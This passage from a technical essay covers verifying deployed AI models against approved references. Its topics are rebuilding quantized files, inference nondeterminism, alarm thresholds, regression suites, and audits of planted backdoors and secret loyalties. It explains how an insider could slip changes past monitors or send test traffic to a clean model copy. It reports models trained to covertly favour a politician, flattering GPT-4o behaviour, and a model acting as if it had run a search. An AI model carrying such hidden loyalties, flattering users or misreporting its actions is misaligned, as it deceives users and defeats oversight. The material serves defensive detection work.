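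The rebuilder also needs the publisher's original calibration file, because a recomputed one may not match it. Liu and Tsai recomputed one publisher's file from the same model and sample text, and none of its 186 entries came out identical. The typical difference was only about 5 parts in 100,000, but using the recomputed file changed 141 of the model's 335 tensors.

A manifest for a converted model should record the following, in addition to the tokenizer, template and other small files:

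| Input | What to record | What went wrong in the tests without it |
|---|---|---|
| Source weights | A hash of the full-precision file | A signature on the converted file alone did not link it to the approved weights |
| Recipe | The format of every tensor | None of 23 versions of one model matched |
| Calibration data | A hash, with the file itself in storage | Recomputing it changed 141 of 335 tensors |
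| Environment | Program version, compiler, processor type and floating-point settings | Default builds on two types of processor disagreed for three of four formats |

The result of 0 out of 198 is weak evidence about AI companies' own practice, since volunteers and third parties publish most of these files and a company can record whatever details it needs about its own conversions. Rebuilding is also easier for a company because it can give the rebuilding team the same type of machine and the same program version. Liu and Tsai got identical bytes every time they repeated a conversion with the same program on the same machine, but they tested conversion on ordinary processors, with models of up to 14 billion parameters. Conversion methods that run on GPUs may not repeat exactly, and a developer that depends on them might have to rely on hardware attestation of the conversion program instead.

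The compiled serving software is ordinary software, so the methods Debian uses apply to it directly. A company that serves one model on three kinds of chip would have to rebuild three versions.

### When an exact rebuild isn't possible

If two conversions can differ without tampering, a mismatch does not prove that someone altered the file. The rebuilder has to judge whether the differences look like rounding or deliberate edits. Liu and Tsai measured both in a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Changing the compiler setting altered about 0.22% of the 4-bit weights, typically moving each one by about 1.4% of the standard deviation of the weights around it. Changing a stored code by a single step typically moved a weight by about 27% of that standard deviation, about 20 times as much. A rebuilder can therefore count the weights that moved more than rounding usually explains and compare that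 count with the count from untampered rebuilds.

How well this works depends on how much the rebuilder knows. With a known pair of environments, the test reliably detected random edits to 0.02% of the weights (about 200,000). A rebuilder who has to allow for several possible environments must tolerate more variation, which raises the detection threshold to about 0.2%, or roughly two million weights in this small model. Someone who chooses which weights to alter, instead of changing them at random, can stay below these thresholds. Liu and Tsai therefore recommend exact rebuilding and use the statistical test only to measure how much tampering could go undetected without exact rebuilding.

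Checking a random sample of the file has a similar weakness. If a file has N blocks and an insider has altered m of them, a rebuilder who checks k blocks at random finds at least one altered block with probability

$$P \geq 1 - \left(1 - \frac{m}{N}\right)^k$$

A model with 7 billion parameters has about 27 million blocks. If the insider altered 100 of them, the rebuilder has to check about 810,000 to have a 95% chance of finding one. If the insider altered only one, the rebuilder has to check 95% of the file for the same chance. Liu and Tsai did all their conversions on one Apple computer and one workstation, so a company with a data center has little reason to check only a sample.

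A model can match the reference at full precision and still behave differently after an honest quantization, so the developer has to test the converted file as well as the original. This testing can also catch honest mistakes. Liu and Tsai cite a 2026 study by Patodiya that ran 327 published GGUF files and found official versions that were defective without any visible error.

### How far anyone can repeat the training

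Rebuilding starts from the approved full-precision weights, so it cannot show whether those weights came from the training run the developer thinks produced them. An auditor could, in principle, repeat the training too, but this is much harder than repeating a conversion. Each training step starts from the result of the previous one, so a rounding difference in the first hour can spread to nearly every weight by the end.

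*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) offered an early solution. "Optimistic" means that people accept the trained model unless an auditor who repeats the training objects. The trainer computes in higher precision than the model needs, rounds the intermediate results, and records which way to round values near a rounding boundary so that the auditor can round them the same way. This method reproduced training exactly across three types of NVIDIA GPU for models of up to 117 million parameters. The largest current models are thousands of times bigger and train on many GPUs at once, and the order in which the GPUs combine their results adds more variation.

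If exact repetition works, the trainer and the auditor can find where their runs diverged by each recording a hash of the weights at regular intervals. If their final hashes differ, they compare the hashes from the middle of the run. If those match, the runs diverged in the second half; otherwise, they diverged in the first. They keep halving the remaining stretch in this way, and with 1,000 saved hashes they need about ten comparisons to find the interval where the runs diverged.

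Progress since then seems limited for large models, as Banerjee and Aarne still described repeatable training as a research problem in 2026. Some researchers are trying to avoid the need to repeat training. Liu and Tsai cite *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026), by Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, which would let a model move towards release only with verifiable claims about its training. This should cost much less than a second training run, but it requires trusting whatever makes the claims verifiable.

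Repeating a whole pre-training run would take as much computing power as the original, which rules it out for most purposes. An auditor could instead start from saved checkpoints and repeat randomly chosen stretches, but repeating one stretch in twenty gives only a 5% chance of catching an insider who altered a single stretch. It would probably make more sense to repeat the last part of post-training every time and sample the rest, because the last part is shorter and a hidden behavior added there has the least time to fade.

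Repeating the recorded training exactly would reproduce the effects of any poisoned data in the record. But it can reveal steps that the record leaves out, such as an extra round of training on undeclared data or a checkpoint that someone replaced halfway through.

### Which insider routes this catches

Tampering is hard to hide from this check in a routine model update, because a rebuilder can convert the updated weights as easily as the old ones. It is easier to hide in an update to the conversion process itself. A new recipe, program version or calibration file legitimately changes the output, and a rebuilder who uses the new inputs will reproduce any tampering in them. Reviewers should therefore approve changes to the conversion process separately from changes to the model.

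| Route | Caught when | Missed when |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training | An auditor repeats the training, and the insider's work is missing from the recorded data and code | The poison is in the recorded data, or nobody repeats the altered stretch |
| Swapped weights | The rebuilder starts from the approved full-precision weights and gets a different file from the one on the servers | The insider replaced the full-precision weights before approval |
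| Altered conversion | A separate team rebuilds the file exactly and the bytes differ | Both teams use the same tampered program or calibration file, or honest variation hides the change |
| Altered serving | Someone rebuilds the serving software from reviewed source code | The change is in a setting, a routing rule or an adapter that the server loads later |
| Altered system prompt | Never, by this check | Always, because a prompt is plain text that nobody compiles |
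| Altered evidence | Several teams rebuild independently and publish their own results | The insider controls the rebuilding machines or the only report of the comparison |

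## Measuring how much an unchanged model varies

A difference in answers suggests that the model has changed only if it is larger than the variation an unchanged model shows, so a developer has to measure that variation. Removing it can also be worthwhile, and the overhead of doing so fell sharply in 2026.

### Why the same weights give different answers

Random sampling is the easiest source of variation to remove. A tester can set the temperature to zero, so that the server always takes the highest-scoring token, or fix the seed, the number that determines the sequence of random draws. *DiFR* (2025) fixes the seed to check tokens against a reference. Answers still vary at temperature zero because of rounding.

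Because computers round after each addition, the order of the additions can change the total. With three significant digits:

$$(100 + 0.4) + 0.4 = 100 + 0.4 = 100$$

$$100 + (0.4 + 0.4) = 100 + 0.8 = 101$$

If a computer keeps only three digits, adding 0.4 to 100 twice gives 100, because it rounds 100.4 down each time. Adding the two 0.4s together first gives 101, because 100.8 rounds up. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 study by the AI company Thinking Machines, adding the same eight numbers in shuffled orders produced 102 different totals.

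The order of addition can vary because servers process many users' requests together, in a *batch*, and the GPU programs that do the arithmetic (kernels) divide up the work according to the size of the batch. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of adding four numbers. For a single request, a GPU may split the sum between two processors and compute (a + b) + (c + d). With four requests, there is enough work to give each processor whole sums, so each one computes ((a + b) + c) + d. Batch size depends on traffic, so the same question can go through a slightly different calculation at noon than at midnight. The content of other users' messages seems not to matter. In the tests reported in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026), only the number of requests made a difference.

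Thinking Machines gave a model with 235 billion parameters the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 distinct answers. The most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 answers gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The company then replaced the model's kernels with *batch-invariant* ones, which add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical.

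Rounding can change a word in an unchanged model's answer where two candidate tokens have nearly equal scores, but it is a poor explanation if the replaced token had a large lead. In *MarginGate*, Chu, Zhou and Zhang (2026) found that changing the batch size altered 0.3–1.3% of tokens in five models, counting only up to the first difference in each answer. After that point the model is continuing a different text, so later mismatches are not further evidence of rounding. In four of the models, the alternative token was always among the top three candidates, but in the fifth, a reasoning model, about 10% of alternatives ranked below 50th.

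Different chips also round numbers differently. Cankaya ran one prompt on seven types of NVIDIA GPU and compared the model's internal numbers. The distance was exactly zero between two versions of the A100, and between the H100 and the newer H200, which share a design. The distance between different designs was 0.45 to 0.58. Such differences can build up over a long answer. In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) found that changing the type and number of GPUs and the batch size shifted a small reasoning model's accuracy by up to 9% and the length of its answers by up to 9,000 tokens. A developer that compares test scores from two kinds of machine could easily mistake this variation for a change to the model.

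Many large models have another source of variation. A *mixture-of-experts* model sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks, called experts, and a tiny rounding difference can change which ones are chosen, so that the token goes through different calculations. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this is why a system that discards inconsistent tokens had to discard 45% on a mixture-of-experts model but 24% on a conventional model of similar size. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) point out in *Vosti* that in some designs each expert also has a limited capacity, so other users' requests can affect which experts process a token.

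### What it costs to remove the variation

With the first batch-invariant kernels, Thinking Machines needed 42 to 55 seconds for a job that normally took 26. vLLM and SGLang, two widely used open-source serving programs, have since added deterministic modes that work in a similar way. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) measured a 24–36% loss of throughput in SGLang's mode. When only one request in a batch of 11 needed a repeatable answer, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels, and throughput fell by 56%.

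Gond and colleagues proposed *verified speculation* instead. The server generates tokens in the usual fast way, then rechecks them in a pass that always has the same shape, for example 64 tokens from each of eight requests, so the floating-point additions always happen in the same order. It accepts tokens up to the first mismatch, replaces the mismatched token with the one from the recheck, and resumes from there. Users see only checked tokens. In the worst of eight workloads, the server had to recompute about 11% of tokens. When one request in 11 needed a repeatable answer, throughput was within 3% of normal.

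If the developer asks for repeatable answers only when it is testing, an insider could alter the server to recognize tests by these requests and send them to a clean copy of the model. The developer should therefore also ask for repeatable answers on a random share of ordinary traffic.

Making every answer repeatable also now adds less latency. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) noticed that many fast kernels already give consistent results, and that results vary because the software switches between kernels as the batch changes. Their system fixes the few values that determine which kernel runs, six to nine in their two main test models, and tunes them for the expected traffic. Latency per token rose to 1.04–1.17 times normal, compared with 1.67–10.3 times for the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang. They tested models of up to 70 billion parameters, far smaller than the largest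 commercial ones. But Cankaya notes that the Chinese developer DeepSeek reports minimal overhead from batch-invariant kernels in its V4 models, which suggests that the approach works at larger scale. Alves and colleagues put the added latency of their own deterministic kernels at about 1.8%.

Cankaya's approach leaves the serving software alone. The calculation is repeatable once the auditor knows what shape it had, so the server only has to write that down. With unmodified vLLM and another standard program, repeated runs matched in every bit as long as these five things stayed the same:

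1. the type of GPU;
2. the exact weights, in the quantized format that the servers use;
3. the way the model is split across GPUs;
4. the versions of all the software, including any custom kernels;
5. the batch size at each step.

Only the last changes from moment to moment, and recording it takes one integer per step. If the server mixes requests whose prompts it is still processing with requests it is already generating tokens for, it also has to record which is which and how long each one is. The auditor also needs the sampling settings and the seed to reproduce the choice of tokens. Cankaya wrote a program that reproduced the GPUs' rounding on ordinary processors, so an auditor might not need the same chips. So far, the program covers only NVIDIA designs and conventional models.

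| Approach | Cost | What an exact rerun needs in addition to weights, hardware, software versions and seed |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang | 1.67–10.3 times normal latency per token | Nothing more, if the mode works for that model |
| Verified speculation | Grows with the share of requests that need it | The shape of the checking pass |
| Fixed kernel choices | 1.04–1.17 times normal latency per token | The values that the developer fixed |
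| Ordinary software with a log | Almost none while serving | The batch size at every step |

A developer has to confirm that its chosen approach works for its own model. Qin and colleagues found that the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang mostly gave identical results on a Llama model, but every configuration still produced mismatches on a Gemma model, some of them caused by how the server split up long prompts or reused earlier computation. Some kernels also add numbers in whatever order the processors finish, and that order cannot be reproduced from a log. Cankaya found this problem in one kernel for 4-bit weights, and switching to another kernel fixed it. *Recency Is the Wrong Axis* (2026) reports that rerunning a model on the same machine gave identical bits at only 30% of positions. The cause was a single attention library, and disabling it made reruns match completely with no loss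 of speed.

### Setting the alarm threshold

Developers that can't rerun the calculation exactly have to decide how much difference to tolerate. The usual way is to compare the reference with itself:

1. List every approved combination of chip, build and serving software.
2. Run the same prompts through the reference model on each combination, many times, under light and heavy load.
3. Compute a difference score for each pair of runs. With n prompts, one simple choice is the average gap between the log probabilities ℓ that the two runs give the same token:

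$$d = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\ell_i^{A} - \ell_i^{B}\right|$$

4. Pool the scores. They show the noise floor.
5. Choose a false alarm rate and set the threshold so that an unchanged model exceeds it that often. With 10,000 scores and a rate of 1%, the threshold is roughly the 100th largest score.

Measuring under heavy load matters because a lightly used test machine understates the variation. In experiments by Gond and colleagues, the server typically had to recompute less than 2% of tokens when all the requests were available at the start, but more than 6% when they arrived at irregular times, as real users' requests do.

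Even a 1% false alarm rate can be unworkable. Suppose a developer has 200 endpoints, the addresses at which groups of servers answer requests, and tests each one every hour. That makes 200 × 24 × 365 = 1,752,000 tests a year, and a 1% rate would produce about 17,500 false alarms, or 48 a day. Staff would soon stop investigating alarms, including real ones. The scale is realistic, since *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a monitor that runs on hundreds of endpoints and uses a statistical test to decide when to raise an alarm.

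One fix is to repeat a failed test and call an investigator only after three failures in a row. If the tests are independent, an unchanged model fails all three with probability 0.01³, or one in a million, which means about two false alarms a year. The retests add about 1% to the number of tests. The developer could instead raise the threshold until a single test gives a false alarm only once in a million tests.

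Both fixes make the test less sensitive. Suppose the scores of an unchanged model follow a bell curve, and an insider's change raises the average score by three standard deviations:

| Rule | False alarms a year | Chance of catching the change in a given hour |
|---|---|---|
| One test at 1% | 17,520 | 75% |
| Three failures in a row at 1% each | about 2 | 42% |
| One test at one in a million | about 2 | 4% |
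| One test at one in a million, with three times as many prompts | about 2 | 67% |

Repeating the test is the best option here. The stricter threshold alone leaves the monitor almost unable to detect changes, and the larger test triples the cost of every check. A 1% threshold is also easier to calibrate, because measuring how often an unchanged model produces a one-in-a-million score would take several million self-comparisons. For a change that stays in place, the lost sensitivity mostly delays detection. At 42% an hour, the chance of catching it within five hours is about 93%. But an insider who alters the model for one hour and then restores it has a better than even chance of escaping detection.

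The calculation assumes that the three tests fail independently, which they won't if they run minutes apart on the same busy server, so retests should be spread over different machines and load levels. If an endpoint has moved to a type of chip not included in the calibration, it will fail every time, and the developer should find that out anyway.

### Noise as cover

An insider can exploit a threshold pooled across different servers. Suppose half the servers normally differ from the reference by up to 0.01 and the other half, on a different chip, by up to 0.10. The pooled threshold will be close to 0.10, so a change that moves the first group by 0.05 will pass, although that is five times the group's normal variation. Setting a separate threshold for each combination of hardware and software prevents this. The list of approved combinations also needs protection, because an insider who gets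 a noisy one added to a pooled calibration raises the threshold for the whole fleet. Major software upgrades give insiders another opportunity, because the developer has to recalibrate afterward and whoever runs the recalibration can influence what counts as normal. In Cankaya's tests, one major update to NVIDIA's software changed a model's internal numbers by 1–5%.

Cankaya also repeated calculations on a different type of GPU to measure what a mismatch between chips can hide. Switching between two methods of 4-bit quantization produced a difference more than 20 times as large as the one between the chips. The effect of changing the batch size was indistinguishable from the effect of changing chips. The experiment did not include deliberate edits to the weights, but an edit with an equally small effect would presumably also pass. An insider who can run the developer's test privately could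 keep adjusting a change until it passes.

Noise also gives engineers an excuse for unexpected results. They can blame rounding and will often be right, so colleagues have little reason to question the explanation. Thinking Machines describes the temptation to loosen the tolerance on a failing test, and someone who wants to hide a change could suggest doing this without seeming suspicious.

If the reference model should reproduce every bit when run under the recorded conditions, the noise floor is zero and any difference needs an explanation other than normal variation. This exact recomputation also helps detect hidden triggers. Further training changes nearly every weight, so it should alter the last digits of the probabilities on almost any prompt, even one without the trigger. The auditor has to compare those probabilities, or a hash of the model's internal numbers, because the output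 text would usually be the same.

An audit can miss some changes. A routing rule that sends one customer to another model doesn't affect anyone else's answers, so the auditor has to check that customer's requests. If the system prompt was altered and the auditor takes it from the server's own log, the answers will still reproduce perfectly, so the auditor should take the prompt from the signed manifest instead.

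An insider could still blame the log, for example by saying that the server recorded the wrong batch size or that someone upgraded a library without noting it. Unlike a vague appeal to noise, the auditor can test this claim by rerunning the request with each of the limited number of plausible batch sizes and software versions. One of the reruns should match every bit if the log was wrong, but almost certainly none will if someone altered the weights.

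## Running a regression suite against the reference, and why it misses rare contexts

Recomputing an answer bit for bit can show that a model has changed, but not how the change affects its behavior. A *regression suite* is a fixed set of prompts and scoring rules that testers run on both the reference model and the deployed version to find differences in behavior. It works well for changes that affect many conversations but badly for changes that appear only in a rare context, and a patient insider would choose a rare context.

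### Choosing prompts and scoring them in pairs

The suite should cover the behaviors an insider has reason to change, which may differ from those a developer measures to promote its model.

| Behavior | Prompts | What the grader checks |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Math and coding problems with known answers | Whether the answer is correct |
| Refusals | Harmful requests, and harmless ones that resemble them | Whether the model refuses |
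| Politics | Matching questions about rival parties and policies | Whether both sides get the same treatment |
| Named people and firms | One request repeated with different names | Whether the advice changes with the name |
| Code security | Programming tasks with a tempting unsafe solution | Whether the code has a known flaw |

*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes adding past failures to such a suite and running it automatically whenever the model version, the prompt templates or the documents behind the system change. The two versions don't have to produce identical text. Testers look for broken rules, such as new factual errors or weaker refusals. A developer worried about tampering should also run the suite on a timer, because an insider won't announce the change. Each run then goes as follows:

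1. Load the reference model with the system prompt and settings from the signed manifest.
2. Send the same prompts to the deployed version through ordinary user accounts, so that the servers treat them like any other request.
3. Ask each prompt several times.
4. Give both sets of answers to one grader that doesn't know which version wrote which.
5. Record the results in pairs, one pair per prompt.
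6. Compare the pairs for each behavior with a tolerance that someone wrote down before the run.

The grader for open-ended answers is usually another AI model, and it has to stay the same too. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a preregistered test of AI essay graders, compared an earlier model version with a later one in five cases and found a clear shift in how harshly the grader scored each time. The direction of the shift varied even within one company's models. If someone upgrades the grader after it has scored the reference, an unchanged model will seem to have changed. An insider who controls the grader could also change it to hide a real difference.

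Running each prompt several times helps separate a real change from chance. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) ran 2,000 multiple-choice questions ten times each on successive model versions, which gave every question its own pass rate. If the reference passes a question 90% of the time, the probability that an unchanged model passes it four or fewer times in ten is about 1 in 7,000.

### How small a change the suite can detect

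Suppose the reference passes 90% of 1,000 independent prompts and the deployed version passes 87%. If testers treat the results as two unrelated samples, the standard error of the difference for an unchanged model is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.9 \times 0.1}{1000}} \approx 0.0134$$

or about 1.34 percentage points. The three-point drop is only about 2.2 standard errors. An unchanged model would show a gap that large, in one direction or the other, in about one run in 40. If the suite covers 20 behaviors with 1,000 prompts each, the chance that at least one shows such a gap is about 40%.

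Pairing helps because both versions find the same prompts easy and the same prompts hard. Suppose the 1,000 pairs look like this:

| | Deployed version passes | Deployed version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Reference passes | 860 | 40 |
| Reference fails | 10 | 90 |

The pass rates are still 90% and 87%, but only the 50 prompts on which the versions disagree carry any information about a change. If nothing had changed, the disagreements should split roughly evenly. With b = 40 and c = 10,

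$$z = \frac{b - c}{\sqrt{b + c}} = \frac{30}{\sqrt{50}} \approx 4.2$$

The same three-point drop is now 4.2 standard errors, which would almost never happen by chance. This assumes the prompts are independent. If a suite has 100 questions and ten rewordings of each, the rewordings of a question will tend to pass or fail together, so the suite gives much less evidence than 1,000 independent prompts.

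Testers also need to fix the tolerance in advance. Otherwise, anyone who wants a release to go ahead or a change they made to survive can argue afterwards that the drop was too small to matter. The versions should count as equivalent only if the whole confidence interval for the difference falls inside the tolerance. Failing to find a significant difference isn't enough, since a suite of ten prompts would hardly ever find one. With 50 disagreements in 1,000 pairs, the 90% interval extends about 1.2 points on either side of the measured difference, so the measured difference must be below about 0.8 points to show that the versions are within two points of each other.

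Each behavior needs its own tolerance. In a suite of 1,000 prompts, a two-point tolerance on the overall pass rate would let 20 answers change from pass to fail. If 20 of the prompts are about one politician, the model's treatment of that politician could change completely without setting off an alarm.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's release of an excessively flattering version of GPT-4o shows how a change in behavior can get through a full review. Engineers had combined several adjustments that each looked beneficial on its own, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, and nobody had tampered with the model. One adjustment added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI later concluded that the combined changes had probably weakened the main signal limiting *sycophancy*, the tendency to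 tell users what they want to hear.

Results on the fixed test sets, including those on behavior, generally looked good, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers reported that it "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and the hands-on testing did not explicitly check for sycophancy. No test in the release process measured sycophancy either, even though OpenAI's written rules for its models discourage it and some of the company's researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. OpenAI weighed the testers' unease against the good results and launched the update.

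The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time. The new model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. On Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt as a stopgap, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first public explanation, attributed the behavior to too much focus on short-term feedback. The company promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, to let behavior problems block a launch even when A/B test results are good, and to announce even subtle updates.

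File hashes, signatures and rebuilds could not have helped, because the servers were running exactly what OpenAI had approved. A regression suite could have caught the sycophancy, which appeared in everyday conversations. A few hundred prompts scored for it would probably have been enough, but nobody had put them in the suite. The A/B test measured whether users liked the answers, and the fault was that the answers were too flattering. A malicious change that also pleased users would do just as well on that test.

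A developer can reduce the first problem by writing tests for every rule in its published guidelines, and by writing new prompts when a tester makes a vague complaint. Neither would help much with a hidden trigger. OpenAI recognized the fault in only two days because so many conversations showed it.

### Triggers that the suite never meets

Banerjee and Aarne consider a constant political bias the least worrying way to subvert a model, because standard evaluations find it fairly easily. Triggered behavior is much harder to find. If a trigger occurs in a fraction q of prompts, the chance that n random prompts include it at least once is

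$$P = 1 - (1 - q)^n$$

To reach 95%, a tester needs about 3/q prompts.

| Trigger occurs in | Chance that 10,000 random prompts include it | Prompts needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 prompts | more than 99.9% | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 63% | 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9.5% | 300,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.1% | 30 million |

A trigger that occurs once in 100,000 prompts will occur 5,000 times a week in deployment if 500 million people each send one prompt a week.

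Even when a prompt includes the trigger, the suite detects the change only if the model misbehaves and the grader notices. If the model acts on the trigger 70% of the time and the grader recognizes the result 90% of the time, the suite needs about 475,000 prompts instead of 300,000. If the grader also wrongly flags one normal answer in 1,000, it will produce about 300 false reports from 300,000 prompts, alongside roughly two real ones. Running the reference on the flagged prompts should eliminate many of the false reports, since the grader will usually flag the reference's answers to those prompts too.

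All of this assumes that the prompts are a random sample of real use. Staff write most suites by hand, and if they leave out the context that contains the trigger, they will never meet it, however many prompts they run. A suite could ask the toy model about suppliers a million times from a test account and get the approved answer every time, because the model recommends supplier Q only to people who write from a government address. Banerjee and Aarne describe a coding agent whose backdoor requires both signs of an American codebase and a company name or government-related string that doesn't appear in the developer's tests.

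They also point out that an attacker could keep the rate of planted security flaws within the normal range for AI-written code. Even a suite that includes the triggering context would then need many samples. If the reference writes flawed code in 10% of tasks and the altered model in 12%, a tester needs about 4,400 tasks in that context for the expected gap to reach three standard errors, assuming the two models' results aren't paired by task.

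The broadest loyalties described in *A research agenda for secret loyalties* lead a model to act whenever it detects an opportunity. A regression suite is more likely to elicit these than behaviors with narrow triggers, but the grader may find them harder to recognize because the model can also select which action to take.

### What auditors found in models with a planted loyalty

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger tested how much an auditor has to know to find a model's secret loyalty. They made models of 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters that favored one politician. When a user with extreme views wanted to take drastic action that would help this politician, the models encouraged it. Otherwise they behaved like normal assistants.

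The researchers gave the auditor five levels of knowledge and tried five techniques at each. The auditor asked the model directly about its loyalty, wrote the opening of the model's answer, wrote the opening of its private notes, had it continue raw text without the chat format, or let it write the user's messages as well as its own. Each model gave 150 answers per level. The table shows the percentage of answers that revealed the loyalty. The researchers checked every apparent success by hand.

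| What the auditor knows | 1.5B model | 7B model | 32B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2. Models can be secretly loyal to someone | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3. Also the condition that activates the loyalty | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 4. The politician, but not the condition | 4.7% | 3.3% | 6.0% |
| 5. Both | 4.7% | 13.3% | 16.7% |

The auditor did worse on three 7B models in which the loyalty examples made up only 12.5%, 6.25% or about 3% of the training data. It succeeded in at most 0.7% of attempts at level 4 and in 0.7–4% at level 5. These models still acted on the loyalty in 56–65% of the conversations that met the condition. The samples are small, so zero successes in 150 attempts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2%.

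The main models acted on the loyalty in about 70% of matching conversations, so five conversations that recreated the right situation would have exposed it more than 99% of the time. Finding that situation was almost all of the difficulty, and asking the model about itself was a poor substitute even when the auditor knew everything. Petri, an automated auditing agent that holds whole conversations, did better at level 5, where it could play the right kind of user and drew out the behavior in 40–50% of its conversations with the three trained models. At levels 1 to 3, it could not reliably tell those models from untrained ones.

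The level 5 test also showed why an auditor needs a reference model. In Petri's conversations, the untrained 1.5B model gave loyal-looking answers 70% of the time, more often than the trained one, apparently because extreme prompts draw extreme answers from small models. Comparing results across names helped. When Lamerton and Roger repeated the test on the 7B model with other politicians' names, 18% of the answers about the right politician revealed a loyalty, compared with 4–8% for the four others.

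A suite of everyday prompts would have shown almost no difference. On ordinary chats, the KL divergence between the next-token probabilities of the main trained models and those of the originals was below 0.005, where zero means identical. That is far too small to change a pass rate, although an exact recomputation would still show that the weights had changed.

### A backdoor that no query test can find

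Adding prompts to the suite won't always expose a hidden change. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that someone who builds a classifier can hide a backdoor that no feasible number of queries will reveal. In their example, a bank hires an outside company to train a model that approves or rejects loans, and the company wants to sell approvals secretly.

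The company uses a digital signature scheme. It treats each loan application as a message m followed by some spare digits z, such as the last digits of the requested amount. The company then wraps the honest model h in a check:

$$\tilde{h}(m, z) = \begin{cases} \text{the attacker's choice} & \text{if } z \text{ is a valid signature on } m \\ h(m, z) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

For a paying customer, the company signs m with its private key and puts the signature in z. Every other application gets the answer the unmodified model would give. A tester would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the two models differ. Even a tester who has seen other people's signed applications can't sign a new one.

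Like most of modern cryptography, the proof assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. The proof also assumes that the tester has limited computing power and that the attacker can build the model freely. The theorem is about classifiers, but a language model's prompt also has plenty of room for a signature.

The signature check in this first construction is visible to someone who examines the model's internals. A second construction hides the backdoor even from a tester who has all the weights and the training data, because the attacker tampers only with the random numbers used at the start of training. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this for small networks with one hidden layer, but left open whether such a backdoor would survive further training.

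The theorem limits what a tester can learn by querying two models, so it matters less to a developer who has a clean reference file and can compare the files directly. The signature check has to be somewhere in the weights or the code, so the altered file will have a different hash. The same is true of the second construction, since two files can both appear clean without being identical. Comparing outputs won't work, even if they are reproducible bit for bit, because the first construction returns the original model's answer on every input without a valid signature.

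The theorem still applies in full when no clean reference exists. This is the case if the insider planted the backdoor before approval, or during an approved update, when the files are supposed to differ.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) describes a limit on what an insider can achieve by poisoning training data. It considers attackers who can influence a model only through how they label training examples, for instance by marking some inputs as triggers. If training on those examples teaches the model to recognize the trigger, anyone else with as many labeled examples can run the same training and learn to recognize it too. The attacker therefore can't install a trigger that is too hard for the defender to learn. This held in experiments on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, where the attacker's success and the defender's rose together with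 a simple secret key and both stayed at chance with a cryptographically hard one.

Kaneko's result doesn't solve the tester's problem, because the defender needs examples of the trigger and finding the first one is the hard part. It also shows only that a defender can reconstruct the trigger, not that a defender can tell whether a backdoor exists. The result doesn't cover attackers who edit the weights directly or control the randomness of training, but comparing the approved and deployed files will detect a weight edit made after approval.

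### Searching more widely

The simplest improvement is to change the prompts between runs, so that an insider can't tune a change to pass them. Developers freeze their suites to compare scores over time, but a developer with a reference model can run new prompts on both versions. It can keep a fixed core for long-term tracking and have a team outside the release process generate the rest in secret. A generator that combines 25 names, 40 topics, 10 kinds of user and 5 languages has 50,000 possible prompts, and a run of 2,000 a night would cover them all in 25 nights. The 25 names could be Banerjee's shortlist of the people and organizations most likely to want a loyal model.

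Lamerton and Roger recommend a similar sweep over possible principals and conditions, but warn that a complete one would be too expensive. Testing 2,000 names under 1,000 conditions, with 20 conversations for each combination, would take 40 million conversations. Most outside auditors could not run that many, but a company that serves hundreds of millions of people a week might be able to. A model may also notice that it is being tested and behave differently.

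Testers can take contexts from real conversations instead of imagining them. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, had unreleased OpenAI models write the next reply in past ChatGPT conversations, then counted how often the replies broke various rules. For the types of misbehavior that a release made at least 1.5 times more or less common, these counts predicted the direction of the change correctly 84% of the time. OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts covers only types of banned content, and for those it predicted the direction correctly 54% of the time, compared with 92% for the new method. An automated review of the replies would also have found a fault that no existing test covered, in which GPT-5.1 used its web browser as a calculator and acted as if it had run a search.

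The method still relies on a random sample, so the coverage arithmetic applies. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a sample of 1 million conversations will probably miss a failure that happens once in 10 million. The method can also badly mispredict how often a particular behavior occurs. Its worst error for GPT-5.4 was predicting 1.7 cases of the calculator fault per 100,000 replies, when the real rate was 35.2.

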